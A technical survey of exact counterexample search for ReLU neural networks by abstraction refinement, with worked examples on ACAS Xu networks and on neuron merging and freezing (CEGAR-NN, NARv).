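# Exact counterexample search for piecewise-linear neural networks by abstraction refinement

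## What an exact counterexample search is

An exact counterexample search either finds an input, within a given set, on which a neural network breaks a stated property, or proves that no such input exists. Abstraction refinement is one way to organise the search. A verifier first replaces the problem with an easier one that can produce false counterexamples but can't miss a real one. It then tests any counterexample it finds on the real network. If the counterexample is false, the verifier brings the easier problem closer to the original and tries again.

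Much of the work on such searches has used the same family of networks, designed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the proposed replacement, 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 units in all. Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network, unlike a finite table, accepts a continuum of inputs, and simulations prove nothing about the inputs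 between those tested.

### Networks made of linear pieces

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. In the networks treated here, each hidden layer takes the vector V of values from the previous layer, computes the weighted sums WV + b, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to every entry. The output layer computes weighted sums without applying ReLU.

A ReLU has two phases. When its input is positive, it is active and passes the input on unchanged; when its input is negative, it is inactive and outputs 0. (At zero the two phases agree.) Fixing the phase of every ReLU makes each unit, and therefore the whole network, a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that produce those phases are the ones that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one per ReLU, so they form a convex region with flat sides. Another choice of phases gives another region and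 another linear formula. The network is called piecewise linear because it consists of these linear pieces, which meet at their edges without a jump.

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to see most of what follows:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), for x in [−1, 1].

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(2x − 1) | Inputs with these phases | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
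| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | x | 0.5 |
| active | active | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 − x | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | none | – | – |

The output is 0 for x ≤ 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1.

### The query and its two answers

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) states the problem in the form that most of this literature uses. A query consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. The task is to determine whether some input meets the first condition while its output meets the second. The output condition describes the bad outcome, so if the answer is SAT (satisfiable), a counterexample exists and the property fails. If the answer is UNSAT, the property holds.

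The input condition is a set of linear inequalities, often just a range for each input. The output condition can take the standard form y > c, where y is a single output and c is a constant. Adding neurons to the network can reduce richer conditions to this form. Suppose a network has three outputs, and the bad outcome is that y₂ exceeds y₁ or y₂ exceeds y₃. Elboher and colleagues add the neurons t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃) and a new output z = t₁ + t₂, which is above zero exactly when at least one of the two comparisons holds. An "and" also works, because a and b are both positive exactly when the smaller of them, a − ReLU(a − b), is positive. This covers the ACAS Xu property that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead. The bad outcome there is that one score is lower than each of the other four. The added neurons are few compared with the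 hundreds already in the network.

On the small network, the query "y exceeds 0.4" is SAT. Every x strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 is a genuine counterexample, meaning an allowed input on which the original network breaks the property. The query "y exceeds 0.6" is UNSAT.

A verification method is sound if every answer it gives is correct. It is exact, or complete, if it is also guaranteed to find a genuine counterexample or prove that none exists, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Working tools mostly compute with rounded numbers, so this guarantee may not hold for them in practice.

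### Testing, attacks and enumeration

The simplest way to look for a counterexample is to try inputs at random. On the small network, one random input in ten makes y exceed 0.4. If the threshold is 0.499, only one in a thousand makes y exceed it, so a thousand random tests fail to find a counterexample more than a third of the time, even though this network has only one input.

Gradient attacks make the search more directed by repeatedly moving an input in the direction that raises y fastest. Starting from x = 0.2, such an attack climbs towards the peak. Starting from x = −0.3, it goes nowhere because the output is flat there. These attacks are fast and often succeed on real networks, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. Li, Song and Li (2026) explain in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*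 that a verifier therefore cannot rule out a region of inputs just because an attack found nothing there. Every test and attack will fail to find an input where y exceeds 0.6, but even a million failures would not exclude a peak that all of them missed.

Enumerating the phases settles the question. For each combination of phases, the solver maximises y subject to the linear inequalities that define the region. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. If some region's maximum exceeds c, the answer is SAT, and the maximising input is a counterexample. If none does, the answer is UNSAT. The table above shows this procedure on the small network, with four linear programs, one of them infeasible.

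The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, which makes the search difficult. Two ReLUs give up to 2² = 4 combinations, and n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ. Only unstable neurons count towards n, meaning those whose input can fall on either side of zero for the allowed inputs. In the example, the two ReLUs receive values in [−1, 1] and [−3, 1], so both are unstable. If the query allowed only x between 0.6 and 1, both would always be active and one linear program would be enough. But a query over a large set of inputs can leave many neurons unstable. If all 300 in an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

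Katz and colleagues tested several general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, all with the answer SAT, and set a four-hour limit. CVC4 and Z3, which decide logical formulas about arithmetic, solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Judging by its logs, the three it solved were those where it could avoid a case split (replacing a problem with two, one for each phase of a chosen ReLU). Reluplex, the dedicated solver that their paper introduced, postpones splits for as long as it can and solved all eight.

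### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues also claimed that the query is NP-complete. This means that every SAT answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast algorithm for the query would give a fast algorithm for every other problem with such certificates. Most computer scientists think this is impossible. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and closed a gap in the proof of each part of the claim.

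The obvious certificate is the counterexample itself. Katz and colleagues proposed it but did not show that some counterexample always has a short enough description, and a number with endlessly many digits cannot serve as a certificate. Sälzer and Lange use the phases as the certificate. Given the phases, a single linear program can check for a counterexample, and a standard theorem about linear programs guarantees that if one exists, there is one with a short enough description. Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the phases rather than the continuum of inputs, because the query takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

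For hardness, both papers start from 3SAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a list of clauses, each made of three variables or negated variables joined by "or". The inputs of the network stand for the truth values. They can be any numbers between 0 and 1, though, so the network has to penalise fractions, and the component that Katz and colleagues designed for this let some fractions through. The corrected construction needs only one hidden layer and one output:

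y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ).

Here |x − ½| stands for the two units ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), and sⱼ adds up the three entries of clause j, counting x for a variable and 1 − x for its negation. With n variables, y reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause has at least one true entry. Sälzer and Lange ask whether y can equal n/2, but a threshold works as well. Suppose that each clause has three different variables and that no truth values satisfy all the clauses. Then, for any inputs, some clause has all three entries at ½ or below. The distances of its three inputs from 0 or 1, together with its penalty, put y at least 1 below n/2. So the query "y exceeds n/2 − ½" is SAT exactly when the clauses have a solution, and a fast verifier for tiny one-layer networks would also solve 3SAT quickly.

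Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks four units wide. A SAT answer can be checked by running the network once on the counterexample, but UNSAT answers have no short certificate in general unless NP = coNP.

All of this concerns the worst network that somebody could construct, so it is little help in predicting how long a search takes on a trained network. In the ACAS Xu experiments of Katz and colleagues, the deepest nesting of case splits listed is 69, for networks with 300 ReLUs, and often a split on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled the phases of all the others. Reluplex was still slow. On one property it took 2.7 hours per network on average for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on four more. Eight years later the worst case had not changed, but *The 6th International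 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on an annual contest between verifiers, lists times between one second and a minute and a half for many ACAS Xu instances.

The hard networks do not seem to be unusual. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard when all weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that adding a little random noise to the weights does not remove the hard cases. The number of inputs also affects the difficulty. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study a closely related query, whether the output is ever positive. For a network with ℓ layers and d inputs, plain enumeration takes time with (ℓ − 1)d in the exponent,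 and they prove that this is essentially the best possible if 3SAT needs exponential time. ACAS Xu has five inputs, while an image classifier has hundreds or thousands.

### The refinement loop

Since size and unsettled phases are what make the query expensive, it is tempting to answer it on something simpler. The loop goes like this:

1. Build an over-approximation, a simpler problem that admits every behaviour of the real network and perhaps some more.
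2. Put the query to the simpler problem, using an exact solver (the back-end verifier).
3. If the answer is UNSAT, stop. The property holds for the real network.
4. If the answer is SAT, run the input that the solver returned through the real network. If y exceeds c there as well, stop with a genuine counterexample.
5. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Refine the over-approximation, which means tightening it while keeping it an over-approximation, and go back to step 2.

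The search treats the two answers differently because the approximation errs in only one direction. Elboher and colleagues build a smaller network N̄ such that N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every input x, where N is the original network. If N̄ never exceeds c, then neither does N. But if N̄ exceeds c at some input, N may or may not exceed c there.

On the small network, the term −ReLU(2x − 1) can only lower the output, so leaving it out gives an over-approximation, ȳ = ReLU(x), with a maximum of 1 at x = 1. If the query is whether y can exceed 0.6, the solver returns SAT on the simplified network. It might return x = 1, which is a spurious counterexample because the real output there is 0. Refinement puts the missing unit back, and the second round ends in UNSAT. If the query is whether y can exceed 0.4, the solver might return x = 0.5, which is a genuine counterexample and ends the search after one round.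 It might also return x = 1, which is spurious even though genuine counterexamples exist. So a spurious counterexample is no evidence that the property holds, and the length of the search depends partly on which input the solver returns.

Elboher and colleagues do all their simplifying at the start and only refine afterwards. After finitely many refinements, the abstract network N̄ is identical to the original network N. No spurious counterexample remains, so the loop stops, provided that the back-end verifier always does. In that worst case, the search has run every earlier round as well as the full query on N, so the method saves time only if it finds an answer sooner.

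Clarke, Grumberg, Jha, Lu and Veith introduced the loop in 2000, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, for checking hardware and software systems with too many states to explore one by one. Their approximation groups states together, and later tools for programs often group them by which predicates from a list they satisfy. The name, usually shortened to CEGAR, reflects the loop's use of spurious counterexamples to determine what to refine.

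In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella applied the idea to neural networks, for the first time as far as they knew. Their networks used logistic (sigmoid) units, whose graph is a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLUs. They covered the curve with boxes of width p. The curve's slope is at most ¼, so it rises by at most p/4 across each box, which determines how tall the boxes must be. After each spurious counterexample, the tool divided p by 1.1 and tried again. This shrank all the boxes equally, wherever the counterexample lay, so Pulina and Tacchella called their method counterexample-*triggered* rather than counterexample-guided.

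They tested a tiny network with six inputs and three hidden neurons. It predicted the position of an industrial robot's arm along one axis from its six joint angles, and all the positions in its training data lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. After 11 rounds and about six seconds, the tool proved that the prediction always stays within ±0.575 metres. For ±0.55 metres, it found a genuine violation. The experiment also shows why it is better to start with a coarse abstraction. On an easier query, which the loop settled in its first round at every setting of p, the solver needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. According to Katz and colleagues, the technique could handle networks of at most 20 hidden nodes.

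No finite number of boxes can reproduce the smooth curve of a logistic unit, so if the network's true maximum is exactly at the safety threshold, refinement can keep shrinking the boxes forever. A ReLU consists of two straight lines, which refinement can represent exactly, so the loop can be an exact method for piecewise-linear networks.

This scheme leaves open what to approximate. A verifier can approximate the network's structure by merging or removing neurons, as in the example above. Li and colleagues contrast this with approximations that keep every neuron but loosen the constraints on their values. A verifier can loosen the activation functions, letting the output of each ReLU lie anywhere in a small region around its graph (the tightest convex one is the triangle relaxation). It can also loosen the sets of reachable values, recording only a box or other simple shape that contains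 everything a layer can produce. In the small network, both ReLUs have outputs between 0 and 1, so boxes alone place y between −1 and 1. This immediately rules out a query such as "y exceeds 1.2" but leaves "y exceeds 0.6" undecided.

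## Merging neurons into a smaller network and splitting them again

Shrinking the network is one way to reduce the computation a query needs. Elboher and colleagues merge neurons within a layer, two at a time, by a rule meant to ensure that merging can raise the output but never lower it. When the smaller network yields a spurious counterexample, they use it to choose a neuron to take back out of its group. Any exact solver can serve as the back-end verifier, and they used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

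### Labelling the neurons

Not every pair of neurons can share a group. In the small network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), one neuron pushes the output up and the other pushes it down. Suppose a verifier replaced them with a single neuron, taking the larger of the two incoming weights and the larger bias, and adding the outgoing weights. The new neuron would compute ReLU(2x), but its outgoing weight would be 1 − 1 = 0, so the merged network would output 0 everywhere. The verifier would then wrongly conclude that y never exceeds 0.4.

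To avoid this, the method first gives every hidden neuron two labels. A neuron is *pos* if its nonzero outgoing weights are all positive and *neg* if they are all negative. It is *inc* if raising its value, with the other values in its layer fixed, never lowers the network's output, and *dec* if doing so never raises the output.

Few neurons in a trained network qualify as they stand, because their outgoing weights usually have both signs. Preprocessing therefore copies these neurons and divides each one's outgoing edges among its copies. Every copy keeps the original's incoming weights, so it has the same value. The next layer receives the same sums as before, so the network's output doesn't change for any input.

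The first pass gives one copy the positive outgoing edges and another the negative ones. The second pass works backwards from the output y, which is inc by definition. Once a layer has its labels, each neuron in the layer before it divides its edges again, according to whether they lead to inc or dec neurons. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the sign of a copy's edges and the label of the neurons they lead to determine its own label:

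| Sign of outgoing weights | They lead to | Label of the neuron | Incoming weights when merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | inc neurons | pos, inc | maximum |
| positive | dec neurons | pos, dec | minimum |
| negative | inc neurons | neg, dec | minimum |
| negative | dec neurons | neg, inc | maximum |

A neuron needs three copies if it has an edge of weight 3 to an inc neuron, an edge of weight 1 to a dec neuron and an edge of weight −2 to another inc neuron. No neuron needs more than four copies, so the network grows at most fourfold. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so it grows to at most 1,200.

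So the method starts by making the problem bigger. This is acceptable because all the neurons in a layer that have the same two labels can then be merged. Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer, or 24 in an ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers.

### The merge rule

Let j and k be two neurons in the same hidden layer with the same labels. Neuron p in the previous layer feeds them with weights aₚ and bₚ, and they feed neuron q in the next layer with weights α_q and β_q. The merge replaces them with one neuron t:

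- its incoming weight from p is max(aₚ, bₚ) if j and k are inc, and min(aₚ, bₚ) if they are dec;
- its outgoing weight to q is α_q + β_q.

Elboher and colleagues assume that all biases are zero. This loses no generality, because a bias is the same as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) state that the merged neuron takes the larger bias if the pair is inc and the smaller if it is dec.

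The argument that merging never lowers the output works one layer at a time. Suppose j and k are inc neurons and the values vₚ from the previous layer are all nonnegative. Then max(aₚ, bₚ)·vₚ is at least as large as both aₚvₚ and bₚvₚ. Summing over p and applying ReLU gives vₜ ≥ vⱼ and vₜ ≥ vₖ, where t is the merged neuron.

In the next layer, if q is inc, then α_q and β_q are both zero or positive, so

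(α_q + β_q)·vₜ ≥ α_q·vⱼ + β_q·vₖ,

and the value of q rises or stays the same. If q is dec, both weights are zero or negative, the inequality turns round, and the value of q falls or stays the same. Raising an inc neuron and lowering a dec neuron both push the output up, if they change it at all. When j and k are dec, the minimum makes vₜ no larger than either of them, and the rest of the argument runs the same way with the directions reversed.

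A merged neuron keeps the labels of the pair it replaces, so the verifier can merge repeatedly, and N(x) ≤ N̄(x) holds after every step.

### A worked example

Elboher and colleagues illustrate the rule with a network of two inputs and three hidden neurons, all pos and inc. With R short for ReLU, it computes

y = 5R(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3R(4x₁ − x₂) + 4R(2x₁ − 3x₂).

Let both inputs range over [0, 1], and let the query be whether y exceeds 40. Merging all three neurons gives the incoming weights max(1, 4, 2) = 4 and max(−2, −1, −3) = −1, and the outgoing weight 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. The merged network is ȳ = 12R(4x₁ − x₂).

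In this network and every partly merged version of it, the output never falls as x₁ grows and never rises as x₂ grows. The maximum is therefore always at (1, 0):

| Neurons merged | Network | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5R(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3R(4x₁ − x₂) + 4R(2x₁ − 3x₂) | 25 |
| 1 and 3 | 9R(2x₁ − 2x₂) + 3R(4x₁ − x₂) | 30 |
| 2 and 3 | 5R(x₁ − 2x₂) + 7R(4x₁ − x₂) | 33 |
| 1 and 2 | 8R(4x₁ − x₂) + 4R(2x₁ − 3x₂) | 40 |
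| all three | 12R(4x₁ − x₂) | 48 |

The query is SAT on the fully merged network. The solver might return (1, 0), where the merged output is 48. The original network outputs only 25 there, so the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier must select a neuron to take out of the group.

It does so by scoring each original neuron. The verifier runs the counterexample through both networks and measures the gap between the merged neuron's value and the original neuron's. For each incoming edge, it multiplies this gap by the difference between the two neurons' weights on that edge, and the largest product is the score. At (1, 0), the three original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4.

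- Neuron 1 differs from the merged neuron by 3 in value, and by 3 and 1 in its weights. Its score is 3 × 3 = 9.
- Neuron 2 has the same value and the same weights as the merged neuron. Its score is 0.
- Neuron 3 differs by 2 in value and by 2 in each weight. Its score is 2 × 2 = 4.

The verifier therefore splits off neuron 1 and leaves the other two merged. The largest output falls to 33, so the second query is UNSAT. This proves the property for the original network without a query on all three neurons separately.

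The score is a rule of thumb and can miss the best choice. In the table, splitting off neuron 2, which scores 0, would have lowered the maximum to 30 instead of 33. Neuron 2 scores 0 because the merged neuron represents it exactly. But the merged neuron takes both of its incoming weights from neuron 2, and these weights inflate the values standing in for neurons 1 and 3. If the threshold were 31, splitting off neuron 2 would settle the query in one refinement, while following the scores would require another. A poor choice can slow the search but can't produce a wrong answer.

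### Refinement and termination

The verifier records which original neurons belong to which group. To refine, it divides one group in two and recomputes the affected weights from the original network. The scoring rule always splits a single neuron off from its group, and Elboher and colleagues leave other ways of dividing a group to future work. The verifier may need several splits in a row to eliminate the counterexample.

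The loop ends because every refinement adds one group, and there can't be more groups than neurons. An ACAS Xu network starts with 24 groups and can reach at most 1,200, which takes 1,176 splits.

In the worst case, every neuron ends up in its own group, and the last query is on the preprocessed network, which can be four times the size of the original. A neuron's copies have the same incoming weights, so they are always in the same phase, but a solver that doesn't exploit this may split on each copy separately.

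Elboher and colleagues also state that a refinement never raises the abstract network's output. Whether this holds depends on the order of the merges. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the same two merges, in adjacent layers, produce different networks when done in a different order.

Splitting merged neurons can make the abstraction less accurate. In a network with identical neurons v₁ = v₂ = ReLU(x), suppose v₁ feeds v₃ with weight 1, v₂ feeds v₄ with weight 1, and y = v₃ + v₄. For positive x, the output is 2x. Merging v₁ with v₂ and then v₃ with v₄ also gives 2x, so this abstraction is exact for positive x. But if the verifier then splits v₁ from v₂ and recomputes the weights, the neuron that stands for v₃ and v₄ receives weight 1 from both, and the output becomes 4x.

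This means that a refinement can bring back counterexamples that the coarser network had already excluded. It doesn't make the answers wrong, because 4x is still an over-approximation, and it doesn't affect termination, which depends only on the number of groups. Computing the weights as if the later layers had merged first avoids the problem, and in this example gives 4x from the start.

### Negative inputs in the first hidden layer

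The argument for the merge rule assumes that the incoming values are zero or positive. This is always true from the second hidden layer onwards, because those layers receive the outputs of ReLUs. The first hidden layer receives the network's inputs, which can be negative.

Take one input x and two neurons with incoming weights −1 and −4 and outgoing weights of 1:

y = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−4x).

Both neurons are pos and inc, so the rule allows the merge. The larger incoming weight is −1 and the outgoing weights add up to 2, so the merged network is ȳ = 2·ReLU(−x). At x = −1, the original network outputs 1 + 4 = 5 and the merged network outputs 2. For x between −1 and 0, the query "y exceeds 3" is SAT for the original network, but the merged network outputs at most 2. The loop would therefore report UNSAT in its first round and miss a genuine counterexample.

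When a negative value multiplies the weights, the larger weight gives the smaller product, so taking the maximum lowers the merged neuron's value instead of raising it. Elboher and colleagues mention the non-negativity condition in the caption to their three-neuron example, noting that x₁ and x₂ are non-negative because they are outputs of ReLUs. They state their general lemma, that the merged output is at least the original for every x, without this condition, and omit its proof for lack of space. The corresponding lemma of Liu and colleagues also lacks the condition.

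The verifier can easily close the gap if the input has a lower bound l. It replaces the input x with x′ = x − l, which is never negative, and adjusts the biases of the first hidden layer to compensate. In the example, x′ = x + 1 turns the two neurons into ReLU(1 − x′) and ReLU(4 − 4x′). Merging them with the larger weight and the larger bias gives 2·ReLU(4 − x′), which is 8 at x′ = 0, above the true value of 5. The verifier could also leave the first hidden layer unmerged, but the abstract network would then be larger.

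Neither paper describes such a step. Elboher and colleagues write that full merging leaves at most four neurons in *each* hidden layer, which suggests that they merge the first hidden layer too. Pixel values between 0 and 1 don't cause the problem, but two of the five ACAS Xu inputs are angles, which can be negative. Both groups have published their code, so running the two-neuron example through it would show whether it avoids the problem.

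If it doesn't, only the UNSAT answers are in doubt, because the loop checks every counterexample on the original network before it reports SAT. In their experiments, Elboher and colleagues compare running times and numbers of solved queries, but they don't report whether their loop and Marabou gave the same answers. The speed of the loop isn't evidence that the abstraction is sound, because a merged network whose output is too low would also produce quick UNSAT answers.

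### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues compared their loop with Marabou alone in two experiments, with a 20-hour limit per query. In the first, they checked two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. In the second, they tested robustness, meaning that a small change in the input should not change the network's advice. For each network, they sampled 20 inputs where the chosen advisory had a much better score than the runner-up. They checked whether the runner-up could match or beat the chosen advisory if each input value changed by at most 0.1.

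| | 90 property queries | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the loop | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time, loop | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average size of the final network | 385 | 104.4 |

The medians cover only the queries that both tools solved. The sizes include input, hidden and output neurons. By the same count, an original network has 310.

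The loop solved 23 more property queries than Marabou, and its median time was about 60 times shorter. Marabou's median was nearly 18 hours, close to the time limit, so it came close to timing out even on most of the queries it solved.

On the robustness queries, the loop's median time was almost 600 times shorter than Marabou's, but it failed on 95 queries, while Marabou failed on only 7. Marabou's median was just 15 seconds, so the loop mostly saved seconds on queries that would have finished anyway, and it sometimes failed where Marabou succeeded. When the first few abstract networks don't settle a query, the loop has to solve a series of networks, each slightly larger than the last. Running Marabou on the original network at the same time would guard against these failures with little extra compute.

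The times also exclude merging neurons and choosing which to split, since they add up only the time Marabou spent on the abstract queries. According to Elboher and colleagues, choosing the pairs to merge took negligible time in comparison.

Marabou was not the fastest verifier for these networks. *nnenum*, which presents another exact verifier, reports that its tool beat all others on ACAS Xu in the first international competition in summer 2020, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The experiments therefore show that merging can speed up Marabou, but not that the combination was the fastest way to answer the queries.

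### Why the final networks differ so much in size

A final network of 385 neurons is larger than the original, but it comes from a preprocessed network of about 1,200. Merging was still eliminating roughly two thirds of those neurons when the loop ended, and Elboher and colleagues suggest that this is why the queries were easier despite the larger size.

Another reason, suggested by the merge rule, is that neurons merged from large groups tend to have fixed phases and so need no case splits. Beyond the first hidden layer, all incoming values are zero or positive. A merged inc neuron takes the largest weight on each incoming edge, and when its group has 50 members (as many as an ACAS Xu layer has neurons), that weight is almost certain to be positive. If the bias is also positive, the neuron is always active. A merged dec neuron takes the smallest weights, which are almost certain to be negative,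 so it is likely to be always inactive.

The difference between 385 and 104 probably comes from the queries. For the robustness tests, Elboher and colleagues picked inputs where the best advisory was well ahead and allowed only small changes around them. The abstract network could then overestimate the output by a lot without crossing the threshold. The two ACAS Xu properties have no such built-in margin, so the loop had to split more neurons to get an answer. Both averages also leave out the queries the loop failed to solve, in which the network may well have kept growing until time ran out.

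### Merging everything or stopping early

The simpler of two ways to build the first abstract network is to merge neurons until no two in a layer have the same labels. Elboher and colleagues expected this to be too coarse, so they also designed a more careful method. It takes a sample of allowed inputs and merges one pair of neurons at a time, always choosing the pair whose largest difference in incoming weights is smallest. It stops once the merged network's output exceeds the threshold on one of the sample inputs.

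In the three-neuron example, the largest weight difference is 3 between neurons 1 and 2, 1 between neurons 1 and 3, and 2 between neurons 2 and 3. The careful start merges neurons 1 and 3 first, which gives the tightest partly merged network, with a maximum of 30.

Merging everything was almost always faster, which Elboher and colleagues had not expected. The final networks in that comparison averaged 269 neurons for the runs with full merging that finished. Elboher and colleagues suggest that full merging needs more rounds but takes less time overall because Marabou solves the coarse queries easily. The settled phases of large groups would explain why those queries are easy.

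The careful start also has a weakness as Elboher and colleagues write it. The algorithm checks the samples after each merge and stops when one exceeds the threshold, but it doesn't undo the merge that caused this. Suppose the samples in the three-neuron example include (1, 0) and the threshold is 40. After the first merge the output there is 30, so the algorithm merges again, reaches 48, and stops with everything merged. Whenever a sample stops the merging, the first abstract query must be SAT, because that sample exceeds the threshold. The solver thus works on a larger network than full merging would give, in a round that cannot prove the property.

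Liu and colleagues later found the opposite when they ran the same tool from both starting points. They ran 900 robustness queries on the ACAS Xu networks for each of four limits on how much the inputs could change, with a one-hour timeout per query.

| Largest input change | Solved (careful / full) | Average time in seconds (careful / full) | Average hidden neurons at the end (careful / full) |
|---|---|---|---|
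| 0.01 | 892 / 884 | 629 / 1,373 | 860 / 828 |
| 0.02 | 815 / 731 | 1,185 / 1,980 | 882 / 824 |
| 0.03 | 497 / 368 | 2,331 / 2,836 | 887 / 784 |
| 0.04 | 327 / 233 | 2,742 / 3,035 | 884 / 684 |

The careful start was faster and solved more queries at every setting. The final networks had two to three times the original's 300 hidden neurons, whereas Elboher and colleagues had reported a two-thirds reduction in size for their robustness queries. Liu and colleagues attribute the growth largely to the preprocessing, which can quadruple the network before the first merge. Their own version, which needs only the inc and dec labels, at most doubles it.

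The shorter time limit doesn't explain the discrepancy. In the earlier experiment, with input changes of up to 0.1, full merging settled about 400 queries in 0.026 seconds or less. In the later one, with changes of 0.04, it settled 233 in up to an hour. A property that holds for changes of up to 0.1 around an input also holds for smaller changes around that input, so the later queries should have been easier, all else being equal.

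The most likely explanation is that the queries were different. Elboher and colleagues chose inputs for which one advisory clearly scored best and compared it only with the runner-up, while Liu and colleagues required that the network's classification stay the same, so that none of the other four advisories could score better. Merging everything is likely to work well when the margin is wide, because a crude abstraction is often enough. When the margin is narrow, most of the merges have to be undone one neuron at a time, with a solver call for each.

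## Removing neurons, reusing earlier answers and other improvements to merging

The merging loop of Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, which later papers call CEGAR-NN, can quadruple a network's size before merging any neurons. After each spurious counterexample, the solver starts from scratch on a slightly larger network. Several groups have since tried to reduce the initial growth and the repeated work.

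### Freezing neurons at their bounds

Liu and colleagues first change the preprocessing so that a hidden neuron in their tool, NARv, has at most two copies, one inc and one dec, instead of four. The inc copy keeps the positive edges to inc neurons and the negative edges to dec neurons, and the dec copy takes the rest. The pos and neg labels are unnecessary because, when two inc copies merge, their weights to inc neurons are never negative and their weights to dec neurons are never positive, which is all the argument for the merge rule requires.

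NARv can also remove a neuron without merging it, by *freezing* it at a constant value. The constant is the neuron's upper bound if it is inc and its lower bound if it is dec, so the network's output can only rise or stay the same. NARv then multiplies the constant by each outgoing weight, adds the products to the next layer's biases and deletes the neuron.

The following network reproduces the outputs in an example by Liu and colleagues. Both inputs lie in [0, 1], and R is short for ReLU:

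y = 2R(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + R(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2).

Both neurons are inc. Merging them gives 3R(4x₁ − x₂ + 2). The first neuron never exceeds 2, so freezing it at 2 instead gives 4 + R(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2).

| Input | Original output | Neurons merged | First neuron frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 4 |

All three networks peak at (1, 0), and freezing loses no accuracy there. At (0, 1), where the first neuron is far below its upper bound, merging is slightly more accurate. So freezing suits neurons with a narrow range, while merging is better for those with similar incoming weights.

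NARv picks the neuron whose range has the lowest midpoint, assuming it matters least to the output, and estimates the loss of accuracy from freezing it and from merging it. For freezing, the estimate is half the width of the range. For merging, NARv multiplies each of the two neurons' midpoints by the relative change in that neuron's incoming weights, then adds the results. In the example the ranges are [0, 2] and [0, 6], so the first neuron has the lower midpoint. The estimate is 1 for freezing it and (3/2) × 1 + (2/7) × 3, or about 2.4, for merging, so NARv would freeze it. NARv keeps removing neurons until the output for a sample input exceeds the threshold, as in CEGAR-NN's careful start.

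Freezing needs valid bounds, and removing a neuron can change the values in later layers. Recalculating all the bounds after every step would be slow. Liu and colleagues prove that one calculation on the original network is enough. Any sequence of steps can be reordered, without changing the resulting network, so that all the freezing comes first, from the last hidden layer backwards, and then all the merging. In that order, nothing before a neuron has changed when NARv freezes it, so its original bounds still hold.

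Freezing is also sound in the first hidden layer when inputs are negative, because the bounds already account for the signs. But NARv also merges neurons, so the doubt about the merge rule in that layer remains.

### Undoing the steps in a safe order

To refine the network, NARv splits a merged neuron or recovers a frozen one. As the example with two pairs of identical neurons showed, the order matters: splitting the pair that had merged first raised the output from 2x to 4x. NARv prevents this with a dependency graph, which records which steps rely on which others in the rearranged sequence:

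- A merge depends on the merges that produced its two neurons, and on every earlier merge in an adjacent layer.
- Any step depends on every earlier freeze in a later layer of the network.

NARv can undo a step only if no remaining step depends on it. In the example, the merge of v₃ and v₄ depends on the earlier merge of v₁ and v₂, so NARv has to separate v₃ and v₄ first, and the output stays at 2x. Liu and colleagues prove that refining in this order never raises the abstract network's output or lowers it below the original's. A counterexample that NARv has excluded therefore can't reappear.

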